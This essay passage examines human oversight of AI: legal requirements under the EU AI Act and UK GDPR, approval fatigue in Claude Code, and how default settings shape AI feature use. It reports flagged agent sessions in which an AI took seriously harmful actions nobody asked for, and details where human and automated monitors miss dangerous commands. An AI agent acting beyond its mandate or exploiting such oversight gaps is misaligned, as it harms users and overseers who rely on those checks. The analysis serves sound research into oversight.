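### What a reviewer needs

For oversight to be meaningful, a reviewer needs information, competence, time, authority and a reason to object.

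A manager who can see that a hiring program gave an applicant 41 out of 100, but can't see the application, lacks information. A shop owner who can't read code lacks the competence to approve a command that an AI agent proposes to run on the shop's website, and may not realise that the command deletes the customer list. A content moderator with 20 seconds per post lacks the time to find out whether a threat is a quotation from a film. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

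A bank employee may see that a fraud detector has frozen the wrong account but lack the authority to unfreeze it. A caseworker has little reason to object to a computer's risk score if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written explanation, especially if managers blame staff only for mistakes they make when they overrule the computer.

Deskilling removes only competence. The other four conditions depend mostly on the employer and the product's design. A team of experts can therefore still fail at oversight, and an employer can sometimes fix the problem without retraining anyone.

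### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers several of these conditions. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants. *Article 14* of the Act requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by scanning faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

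These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as lifts. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

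The AI Act is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias, but researchers doubt that this will achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can warn reviewers about overreliance, but the employer decides how many cases they must finish. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover effective oversight. It is easier for an inspector to check that a system has a stop button than to check whether a tired reviewer would press it.

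Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, as refusing a loan might. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* sets out exceptions, including decisions necessary for a contract. Even then, people can usually ask for a human to intervene. European guidance quoted by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, requires a reviewer with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

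Britain has since rewritten its version of the rule. Under *Article 22A* of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must really be able to influence the outcome before it takes effect, be competent to judge the case, and be free and empowered to decide it differently, so a "rubber stamp" doesn't count. The regulator's detailed guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A code that courts must take into account will follow.

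Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that employers described their hiring tools as support for human decisions, but the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, often found no meaningful human involvement.

Most features in Gmail or Firefox fall outside all of these rules. The British provisions, for example, cover only significant decisions about a person, according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* Someone who sends an AI reply without reading it has no legal duty to review it meaningfully.

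### Does a reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do the checking the policies require. The second is that requiring human oversight can do harm, because the promise of a check legitimises algorithms that governments perhaps shouldn't use at all. The policies create a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, front-line staff get the blame instead of the officials who chose the system.

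Green proposes "institutional oversight," in which agencies would have to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review that justification.

Some reviewers do catch errors. Green acknowledges evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. They could draw on information besides the score, which may be why they did better than reviewers elsewhere.

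A weak check is still better than none if the agency would use the algorithm anyway. Suppose the algorithm decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, and reviewers correct 10 of those. If the agency instead uses it for 2,000 cases because human review was promised, then at the same rates 80 wrong decisions get through instead of 40. Whether that is worse overall depends on how many mistakes people would have made in the extra 1,000 cases without the algorithm. The second flaw Green identifies therefore matters most where a system is approved because of the promise of human review, and it is hard to measure how often that happens.

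### Explaining the system to its users

If reviewers accept mistakes because they don't understand the AI, explaining it to them should help. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Each had 15 to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When they pressed the tab key, the assistant offered up to five suggestions, and the researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five.

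Before writing, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, including how a language model produces suggestions and how the system filters them.

The people who had learned more about the assistant accepted more of its mistakes. Of the suggestions they accepted, 22.6 percent contained a planted error, compared with 14.6 percent for the other group. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.084), but they accepted significantly more flawed suggestions per word (p = 0.015), and their finished letters contained more errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have made people trust it too much.

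This result is tentative. The analysis of accepted mistakes was exploratory, and a pilot study with eight people had suggested the opposite. Only 42 percent of the group that saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67 percent of the other group. When the researchers took native language into account, neither difference in accepted mistakes was statistically significant. The two groups' letters were also equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

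Both groups chose flawed suggestions less often than the roughly 40 percent expected from random picking, so they did some checking. Everyone noticed that the assistant made mistakes. The extra explanation covered how the assistant worked, not how often it was wrong. The error rate is probably more useful to a reviewer, who can understand how an assistant works without knowing how reliable it is.

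Participants also had to ask for each suggestion, and several said this made them feel in control. The study therefore doesn't show how well people would catch mistakes in text that appeared by default.

### How often an agent asks

A default setting can determine whether a person reviews any of an AI agent's actions. An agent that writes software may run hundreds of commands in a day, some of which delete files or send data elsewhere. It can ask the user before each action, ask only before risky ones, or approve its own actions.

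Microsoft's VS Code lets users choose how much of an agent's work they must approve. GitHub (2026) describes three permission levels, called Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. In Autopilot, which was a preview when GitHub announced it, agents approve their own actions, retry after errors and keep working until they finish the task. Users pick a level for each session, so someone can let an agent run freely on a hobby project and still check its work on the company's payment system.

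Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could also turn off these requests, and many did as they gained experience.

Anthropic measured this in a study that appeared in February 2026. New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent, according to Blockchain News. Yet the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work that Claude does before it hands back to the user.)

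In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic interprets the trend as "a steady accumulation of trust". It also notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences. Some new users may have wanted fewer approval requests from the start but not yet found the setting.

The interruptions suggest that experienced users are still watching. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual. They have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work.

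Other explanations for the higher interruption rate are less flattering. A user who approves every action can stop Claude by refusing, while a user who has turned approvals off can only interrupt. Some interruptions may therefore replace refusals that the study would have counted separately. Turns may also contain more actions when nobody has to approve them. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a new user's turn contains five actions and an experienced user's contains 15. Interrupting 5 percent of the short turns means one interruption per 100 actions, and interrupting 9 percent of the long ones means 0.6 per 100. The experienced user would then interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds according to jc-aiwiki, so longer turns can't fully explain the difference unless the two groups' turns differ a lot.

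People who reach 750 sessions also differ from people who try the product and leave. They are probably better programmers with harder tasks, and they might have interrupted the AI more from the first day.

### Ninety-seven percent approved

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans so that they no longer ask the user about each action (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Instead, an automated check reviews the actions, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. People can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, so opting out is very easy for anyone who knows about it. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

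The company's main reason was that users approved 97 percent of the permission requests. By itself, this figure doesn't show that anyone was careless. If only 1 percent of the commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent.

A better test is whether people notice a command that they should refuse. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The researchers had changed only the text, so approving it did nothing. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

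This is direct evidence that approval can become automatic. It happened within a single session, too quickly for anyone to have lost a skill, so the fifth step of the argument doesn't depend on the fourth. It doesn't depend on a default that favours the AI either, because the testers had the cautious setting, under which nothing happens until a person agrees. They seem to have learned to say yes because they were asked so often.

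The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. A programmer whose own files are at risk would presumably read more carefully. But real programmers answer far more than 50 requests, and nearly all of those are harmless.

The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents work longer without stopping, so it had an interest in this result. Its article doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the study, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100 percent.

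In this study, human review added little to the automated check, because the testers mostly noticed dangerous commands that the check also caught. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, and because an AI model did the grading.

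### Complacency or earned trust

People may check an AI less because they have become complacent or because they have learned that it rarely makes mistakes. Both lead to the same settings and the same high approval rate.

Someone with well-founded trust would approve routine commands, such as listing the files in a folder, without checking them, but would still look closely at one that deletes a database. A complacent person would approve both without checking. Most of the testers approved a plainly dangerous command, as a complacent person would.

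But people who use Claude Code for their own work reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections have little to do with safety, because a user may just prefer a different approach. Still, people evidently read the plans. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, while the user is thinking about the task, whereas a permission request interrupts the user in the middle of something else for approval of one line of code.

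Whether it is reasonable to check less also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A programmer can reasonably stop checking an agent that errs once in 1,000 actions if every error is easy to undo, but not if one of those errors could publish customers' passwords. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it changes important live systems.

The February figures are compatible with earned trust, and they don't conflict with the August experiment, which shows complacency among people who have to approve everything. A user who turns off approval prompts and watches for trouble may oversee the agent better than one who clicks "approve" 200 times. Anthropic could test this by showing the planted command to experienced users in both modes and counting how many stop it.

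### Fewer checks, better chosen

A simple calculation shows when fewer checks are better. All the numbers in it are invented. An agent takes 200 actions a day, of which 1 percent, or two, are harmful. The number of harmful actions that get through is

harmful actions × (1 − share that reach the reviewer × share of those that the reviewer catches).

If two harmful actions come up for approval each day and the reviewer checks each action individually, catching 80 percent of the harmful ones, an average of 0.4 get through each day. If the reviewer clicks automatically and catches 20 percent, 1.6 get through. Over 250 working days, 100 harmful actions get through in the first case and 400 in the second.

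Now suppose that the software picks out the 20 riskiest-looking actions, which include 90 percent of the harmful ones, and sends only those to the reviewer. With only 20 decisions to make, the reviewer pays attention and catches 80 percent of the harmful actions they see. The review stops 72 percent of all harmful actions and lets 0.56 a day through, about a third as many as when the same person clicks through all 200.

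The selective review can take as much time as reviewing every action. Spending six seconds on each of 200 actions takes 20 minutes, and so does spending a minute on each of 20. The reviewer would also see a harmful action about once in every 11 checks instead of once in every 100, which gives them more reason to keep looking.

| Review (invented numbers) | Harmful actions that reach the reviewer | Caught by the reviewer | Get through per day |
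|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, attentive | 100% | 80% | 0.40 |
| All 200, automatic | 100% | 20% | 1.60 |
| 20 riskiest, attentive | 90% | 80% | 0.56 |
| 20 at random, attentive | 10% | 80% | 1.84 |

The table also shows when selective review fails. Checking everything would be best if the reviewer could stay attentive through all 200 actions. If the software chose 20 actions at random, more harm would get through than with automatic clicking. With these numbers, selective review lets less harm through than automatic clicking only if the selection includes more than a quarter of the harmful actions.

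That isn't a demanding standard on average, but averages can hide the worst cases. If the software classifies an action as harmless, nobody reviews it, even though it may be the one that does the most damage. So someone has to check how the software selects actions for review, for example by reading a sample of those it let through. This resembles Green's institutional oversight, in which people examine whether the whole arrangement works instead of approving its decisions one at a time.

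### Loosening oversight in stages

An organisation can also reduce its checks on a schedule. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review the AI's decisions afterwards. From then on, they check a weekly sample.

Approval in advance can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it, while a later review can only correct it. The later review also wouldn't count as meaningful involvement under the ICO's test, which requires influence before a decision is applied. A weekly sample misses most individual mistakes but can show that the AI has started making more of them.

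The first two stages can also give limited evidence of how far the AI can be trusted. If doctors find no serious mistakes in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 cases without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 would have only a 39 percent chance of appearing in those 500 cases. These figures assume that doctors notice every mistake, but a doctor who has approved dozens of sensible acne creams in a row may not read the next one closely.

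The clinic could add a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's attention, such as letting the AI prescribe only from a short list of mild creams. Even a prescription that nobody checked would then probably do only limited harm.

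## Other ways to set the default

A company that releases an email program with AI drafting has to choose whether the feature starts on or off, and that choice determines whether people who never open the settings get AI drafts. Objecting to defaults in general therefore makes little sense, but some defaults are easier to justify than others.

### Three standards

Suppose a friend emails to ask for help moving house on Saturday, and the email program shows a draft reply that begins "Happy to help!" before the user has thought about the request. Whether such drafts should be on by default depends on the standard one applies.

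In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". On this view, the drafts should be on if users would choose them once they understood how the drafts work and what the downsides might be, and many busy adults probably would.

Counting how many people want a feature can mislead, though, because some care more than others. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, a review of 61 studies, notes that changing a default can leave some people better off and others worse off. Suppose 60 of every 100 users would save 10 seconds a day with the drafts, and the other 40 would lose 20 seconds a day reading and deleting them. If the drafts are on by default and nobody changes the setting, they save 600 seconds a day and waste 800. "Off" is then the better default,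 even though most people would prefer "on".

A default might also protect an ability that people may want later, such as turning down a friend without offending them. Leaving the drafts off is the more cautious choice because it is easier to undo. Someone who regrets it can turn the drafts on in a minute, but someone who never learned to write a difficult message would need much longer to learn. The same argument would count against spell-checkers and calculators, so it also requires evidence that the feature weakens a skill and that people would miss that skill. That evidence is much stronger for learners than for experienced adults.

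The remaining standard is whether the default leaves the decision to the user. According to Lemken, people keep their autonomy if they know their options and feel free to choose what they think best. The review counts an opt-out as costly if it takes more than a minute, costs the equivalent of more than a euro, or isn't possible for everyone. Someone who knows Gmail's settings can turn Gemini off in under a minute, but they would lose their sorted inbox, which could easily be worth more than a euro to them.

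Opt-outs that take effort also make it hard to tell what people want. In an experiment that Lemken reviews, 34 percent of participants accepted a preselected donation when they could easily change it, and 59 percent did when they had to solve small puzzles to change it. In a study of school lunches, parents had to phone to change their child's menu. All of them kept the unhealthy menu when it was the default, and 98 percent kept the alternative when that was the default. The lunch orders therefore showed almost nothing about which menu parents preferred.

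Even if suggested replies are easy to turn off, a user who leaves them on sees "Happy to help!" before deciding whether to help on Saturday. Every message comes with a suggested decision. If the program had the user choose yes or no before it drafted a reply, the user would make the decision and still avoid most of the typing.

The standards can conflict. A student might want the drafts, know how to turn them off, and still learn less because of them. For an adult's private email, it seems reasonable to give most weight to what the adult wants. A school has a stronger reason to protect writing skill, since teaching writing is part of its job.

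### When preferences follow the default

The "as judged by themselves" standard works best if people's preferences don't depend on the default. But Lemken cites two studies in which a default kept influencing people after researchers removed it. People can get used to a thicker dessert, for example, and come to prefer it. A company could likewise turn AI drafts on by default, wait a year, and cite a survey in which most users say they like them.

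A preference that changes with experience isn't necessarily a mistake, as with the Google users who came to like Bing after trying it. A company could test whether the starting setting affects preferences by giving half of its new users drafts for a month while the other half went without, then swapping the groups and asking everyone which setting they wanted. If about the same share of each group chose drafts, the starting setting would hardly matter. If 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other chose them, what users want would depend on which setting they had first, and the company would need another reason for its default.

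People may also misjudge what makes them want help. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and MIT, tested 50 people who regularly handle email at work. The researchers described 16 situations in which a project manager has to answer an email, varying the urgency of the request, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. Each participant saw 15 pairs of these situations and chose the email in each pair for which they would rather have an AI draft. Afterwards, they ranked the four factors by importance.

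Effort predicted people's choices best, and urgency didn't predict them at all. Yet participants ranked urgency first on average. The paper exaggerates in calling this "a complete preference inversion", because participants considered the two almost equally important. Urgency had an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, where 1 means most important. With only 16 situations, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of urgency.

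Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices. A rule based on participants' own rankings was right 57.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than a rule that gave all four factors equal weight (58.9 percent). A rule based on their actual choices was right 61.3 percent of the time. This last rule had an advantage because the researchers derived it from the same choices it had to predict, but it was still only 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the rule based on rankings.

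The paper concludes that companies should learn from what users do instead of asking them to specify when they want help. But defaults also influence what users do. If someone accepts drafts only because they are already on the screen, a program that learns from this behaviour will show even more of them. People can also know what they want while misjudging why they want it. The study asked which emails people would want help with, not whether they wanted unrequested drafts at all.

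More usefully, the paper found that people wanted drafts for emails that take work. In about 13 percent of their explanations, they rejected AI for simple replies. One-click answers to easy questions may therefore offer help where people want it least. Unfortunately, the emails that take the most work probably also exercise the most skill.

### Off until turned on, or asking first

An opt-in default lets people work as before until they decide they want AI. Its main drawback is that some people who would like the feature never turn it on. A study of bus tickets in Lemken's review gives a rough idea of how many people a company can miss this way. In the study, 17.7 percent of customers paid extra to offset their carbon emissions when they could ignore an unticked box, and 26.5 percent did when they had to answer yes or no. So about nine in every 100 customers paid only because the company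 made them answer. Some of them may have felt guilty about refusing, which is less likely when the question is about email drafts.

Active choice avoids the problem by asking everyone. In the studies that Lemken reviews, it tends to produce results closer to those of the designer's unwanted default than to those of the preferred one. On a mock government website, for example, 46 percent of people chose an electronic identity card when nothing was preselected, compared with about three-quarters when the card was preselected. If AI features follow this pattern, far fewer people would use AI if they were asked than if it were already on, which may be one reason companies don't ask. The pattern isn't universal, since almost as many people agreed to donate their organs when they had to choose as when they were donors by default.

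The wording of the question also affects what people choose. In one set of restaurant experiments, calling a meal the "dish of the day" raised the share of diners who ordered it from 34 to 60 percent. Labeling AI drafts "recommended" on a setup screen could have a similar effect, so a company that wants to know what people prefer should give both answers equal prominence.

People asked during setup also have to answer before they have seen the feature. An email program could instead show five drafts, ask whether the user wants more, and stop if the user doesn't answer. People would then discover the feature without searching for it and could base their answer on some experience. But a program with 20 AI features can't interrupt people 20 times, so the company would have to group related features or ask only about those that matter most.

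### Help on request and thinking first

A feature can also be available but produce nothing until someone asks. This gives people time to think and lets them decide which tasks they want help with. This default prevents the interruptions that participants described in *Reactive Writers*, but not the growing reliance seen in the chess trial or the weaker sense of ownership that Zhang and colleagues found. Writing a prompt also takes work, especially for someone who types slowly.

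A stricter design makes people give their own answer first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested this and similar "cognitive forcing" methods in an experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to make a decision before they saw the AI's advice, while others had to wait for the advice or click to see it. These methods reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the methods helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who don't.

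In later experiments, though, doctors who assessed each case before consulting an AI did no better than those who had AI from the start, and neither did students who read alone before getting an AI tutor. Answering first may still help when the AI is often wrong, or when the point of the task is to practise.

Requiring people to write something before they see suggestions makes everyone do extra work every time. A school essay program could reasonably require a paragraph first, but an email program that did the same before suggesting "Thanks, see you then" would only annoy people.

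### Questions instead of sentences

An AI can also offer hints or questions and leave the answer to the user. This approach worked well in Bastani and colleagues' maths experiment, but BIT's reflective assistant had no detectable lasting effect.

Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, compared questions with suggested text in a much more personal kind of writing. They asked 401 people to spend at least 15 minutes writing either a thank-you letter or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw suggested words in their text whenever they paused for about a second, and could accept them with the tab key. The others got questions beside the text after 20 seconds without typing, or sooner if they asked for them. One question was how a friendship had influenced the writer's experience of a hobby.

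People who got suggested text found the system easier and more pleasant to use. Their balance of positive over negative feelings also improved by about 0.8 to 1.6 points on a scale from −24 to 24, but it didn't improve for people who got questions. The difference is small, and the researchers tested six measures of well-being without correcting for the number of tests. Life satisfaction, gratitude and the feeling of being morally uplifted rose about equally with both kinds of help.

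When people used a slider to divide ownership of the text between themselves and the AI, those who got questions gave themselves a larger share than those who got suggested text. But a separate set of survey items about ownership showed no significant difference, and neither did the sliders for control and leadership. Among people who got suggested text, those who accepted more of it felt less ownership. In their comments, 12 percent of the people who got questions said the help made them think more deeply, compared with 2 percent of those who got suggested text.

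About 16 percent of the people who were supposed to get questions reported that the assistant never appeared or didn't work, compared with 11 percent in the other group. This may partly explain the lower ratings for ease of use. One kind of help took 20 seconds to appear and the other took one, which may also account for some of the differences. Everyone had AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have felt better or worse writing without it.

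The help that people found more pleasant also left them with a weaker claim to the text, which makes the default harder to choose. A company that looks only at satisfaction would probably choose suggested text. For a thank-you letter, many people might choose the questions if they knew this. Some would want no help until they asked for it. One participant wrote, "I wish I could not see it until I knew I needed it."

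### An off switch with no penalty

Whatever default a company chooses, it can add a single switch that turns off AI and nothing else, as Firefox does. People then don't have to find each feature separately or give up a sorted inbox to turn off AI drafts. The donation experiment suggests that making it easier to opt out matters, because the share of people who kept the default was 25 percentage points lower when they could opt out without solving puzzles.

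A switch that turns off all AI does much less for people who never think about the setting. Only 1 percent of Firefox users have blocked all of its AI, and being able to turn AI off easily can't help someone who doesn't notice a problem. A single switch also doesn't suit a person who wants AI to describe images but not to write, so it works best alongside separate controls for each feature. Building the switch and the separate controls takes some work, but they have almost no downside for users.

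### Who loses when AI is off

The people who would gain the most from AI may be the least likely to turn it on. Someone with arthritis may find every keystroke painful, and someone with dyslexia may spend ten minutes checking a short email. Both might benefit from suggestions, but they would first have to learn that the feature exists and find it in a settings menu that may be hard to read or use. A person who has just moved to a new country may not know the word for the setting.

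A feature can be worth leaving on even if it helps only a few people. Suppose drafts save five minutes a day for each of five people who find typing difficult, and waste ten seconds a day for each of 95 others. In total, the drafts save 25 minutes a day and waste about 16.

An AI feature sometimes benefits someone other than the person who controls its setting. When Firefox drafts a description of an image in a PDF, the user who adds the image may gain little, but a blind reader may depend on the description. If the feature were off by default, many users would never turn it on, and the reader couldn't turn it on for them. This is a strong reason to keep it on by default, though a wrong description can mislead a reader who has no way to check it.

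There is little direct evidence about who loses from opt-in AI. Lemken cites a review of efforts to encourage healthy eating, which found that changing how choices were set up tended to narrow the gaps between social groups, while providing information tended to widen them. An opt-in feature with a good explanation might similarly reach mostly confident users with time to read it. But the findings on food may not apply to software, and if a feature that is on by default is harmful, the harm will fall on the people who never open settings to turn it off.

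A person's first language doesn't show which default would suit them. AI could save second-language writers a lot of time, as Fourie argues, but those still learning the language may want the practice.

Companies could ask a short question during setup, such as whether the user finds typing or reading difficult, and turn on the relevant features for people who say yes. They could also offer AI help to anyone who turns on a screen reader or dictation. These steps would reach more of the people who need help than an ordinary opt-in would, without turning on drafts for everyone. Companies would need to handle this information carefully, since it could reveal a disability.

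### What the law does about defaults

Regulators in several countries have acted against companies that added AI to products people already used. The cases concern prices, information and competition, and none addresses lost skill.

Microsoft added Copilot to the home versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel, and raised the price, which for an individual went from 109 to 159 Australian dollars a year. Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), took the company to court in October 2025. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365* alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers that they could either accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan with the old features at the old price, but customers saw it only after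 they had clicked "Cancel subscription". The regulator wants penalties and compensation, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

Britain and Italy opened similar investigations in 2026. In Britain, the plan with Copilot costs £84.99 a year and the Classic plan £59.99 (Stanciuc, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, 2026). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is examining whether Microsoft gave customers clear information about their options before they renewed. The CMA says it will give an update by the end of the year and stresses that it hasn't found any breach of the law (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026).

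In *PS13129*, the Italian Competition Authority is concerned that Microsoft may not have made it clear enough that the subscription now included AI. Reuters' *Italy regulator probes Microsoft over 'Microsoft 365' price hike* adds that the authority might treat the practice as "aggressive", because Microsoft moved people to the more expensive plan unless they opted out. This comes closest to objecting to the default itself. But if all three regulators succeed, customers will mainly get clearer information and perhaps some money back, and those who stay on the Copilot plan will still have the same AI in Word.

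Meta added its Meta AI assistant to WhatsApp, which it owns, by default in March 2025. That July, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing its dominant position by "imposing" the assistant on users (*A576*). In November, the authority extended the case to new terms that kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp. One of its concerns, according to DLA Piper (2025), was that people's reluctance to change their habits would make them less likely to switch to a competitor.

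Italy closed its case in June 2026 because the European Commission was already investigating the same issue there (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*). A day later, the Commission ordered Meta to give rival assistants free access to WhatsApp until its own investigation ends. That investigation concerns Meta's policy of blocking other AI providers (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*), so the original question about installing Meta AI by default may never get an answer.

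Meta said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach" because it lets some of the world's largest companies use a paid service for free. The order can last until June 2029 (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The investigation was still open in October, when the Commission published its full reasoning, summarised in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order helps people who want a different chatbot in WhatsApp but does not help those who want no chatbot there.

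A planned European law, the Digital Fairness Act, could deal with defaults more directly. It would cover manipulative interface designs and subscriptions that are hard to leave, among other things. The European Commission consulted the public on it in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on the text, so companies don't have to comply with it yet.

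Privacy law has probably done more to change AI defaults so far, and is apparently why Gmail's smart features are off by default in Europe. Requiring consent protects data, but it also means that Europeans who leave the setting alone write their own replies.

A regulator can more easily show that a customer paid £25 too much than that a setting made the customer write worse. A government that wanted to protect skill or judgment might therefore do better to regulate the choice than to prove the harm. Lemken suggests that governments could require active choice where a company's default harms consumers, and notes that companies would find this hard to oppose because it doesn't take the decision away from anyone. Europe's cookie banners show how such a rule can fail. If every program has to ask about AI, many people will click whichever button dismisses the question.
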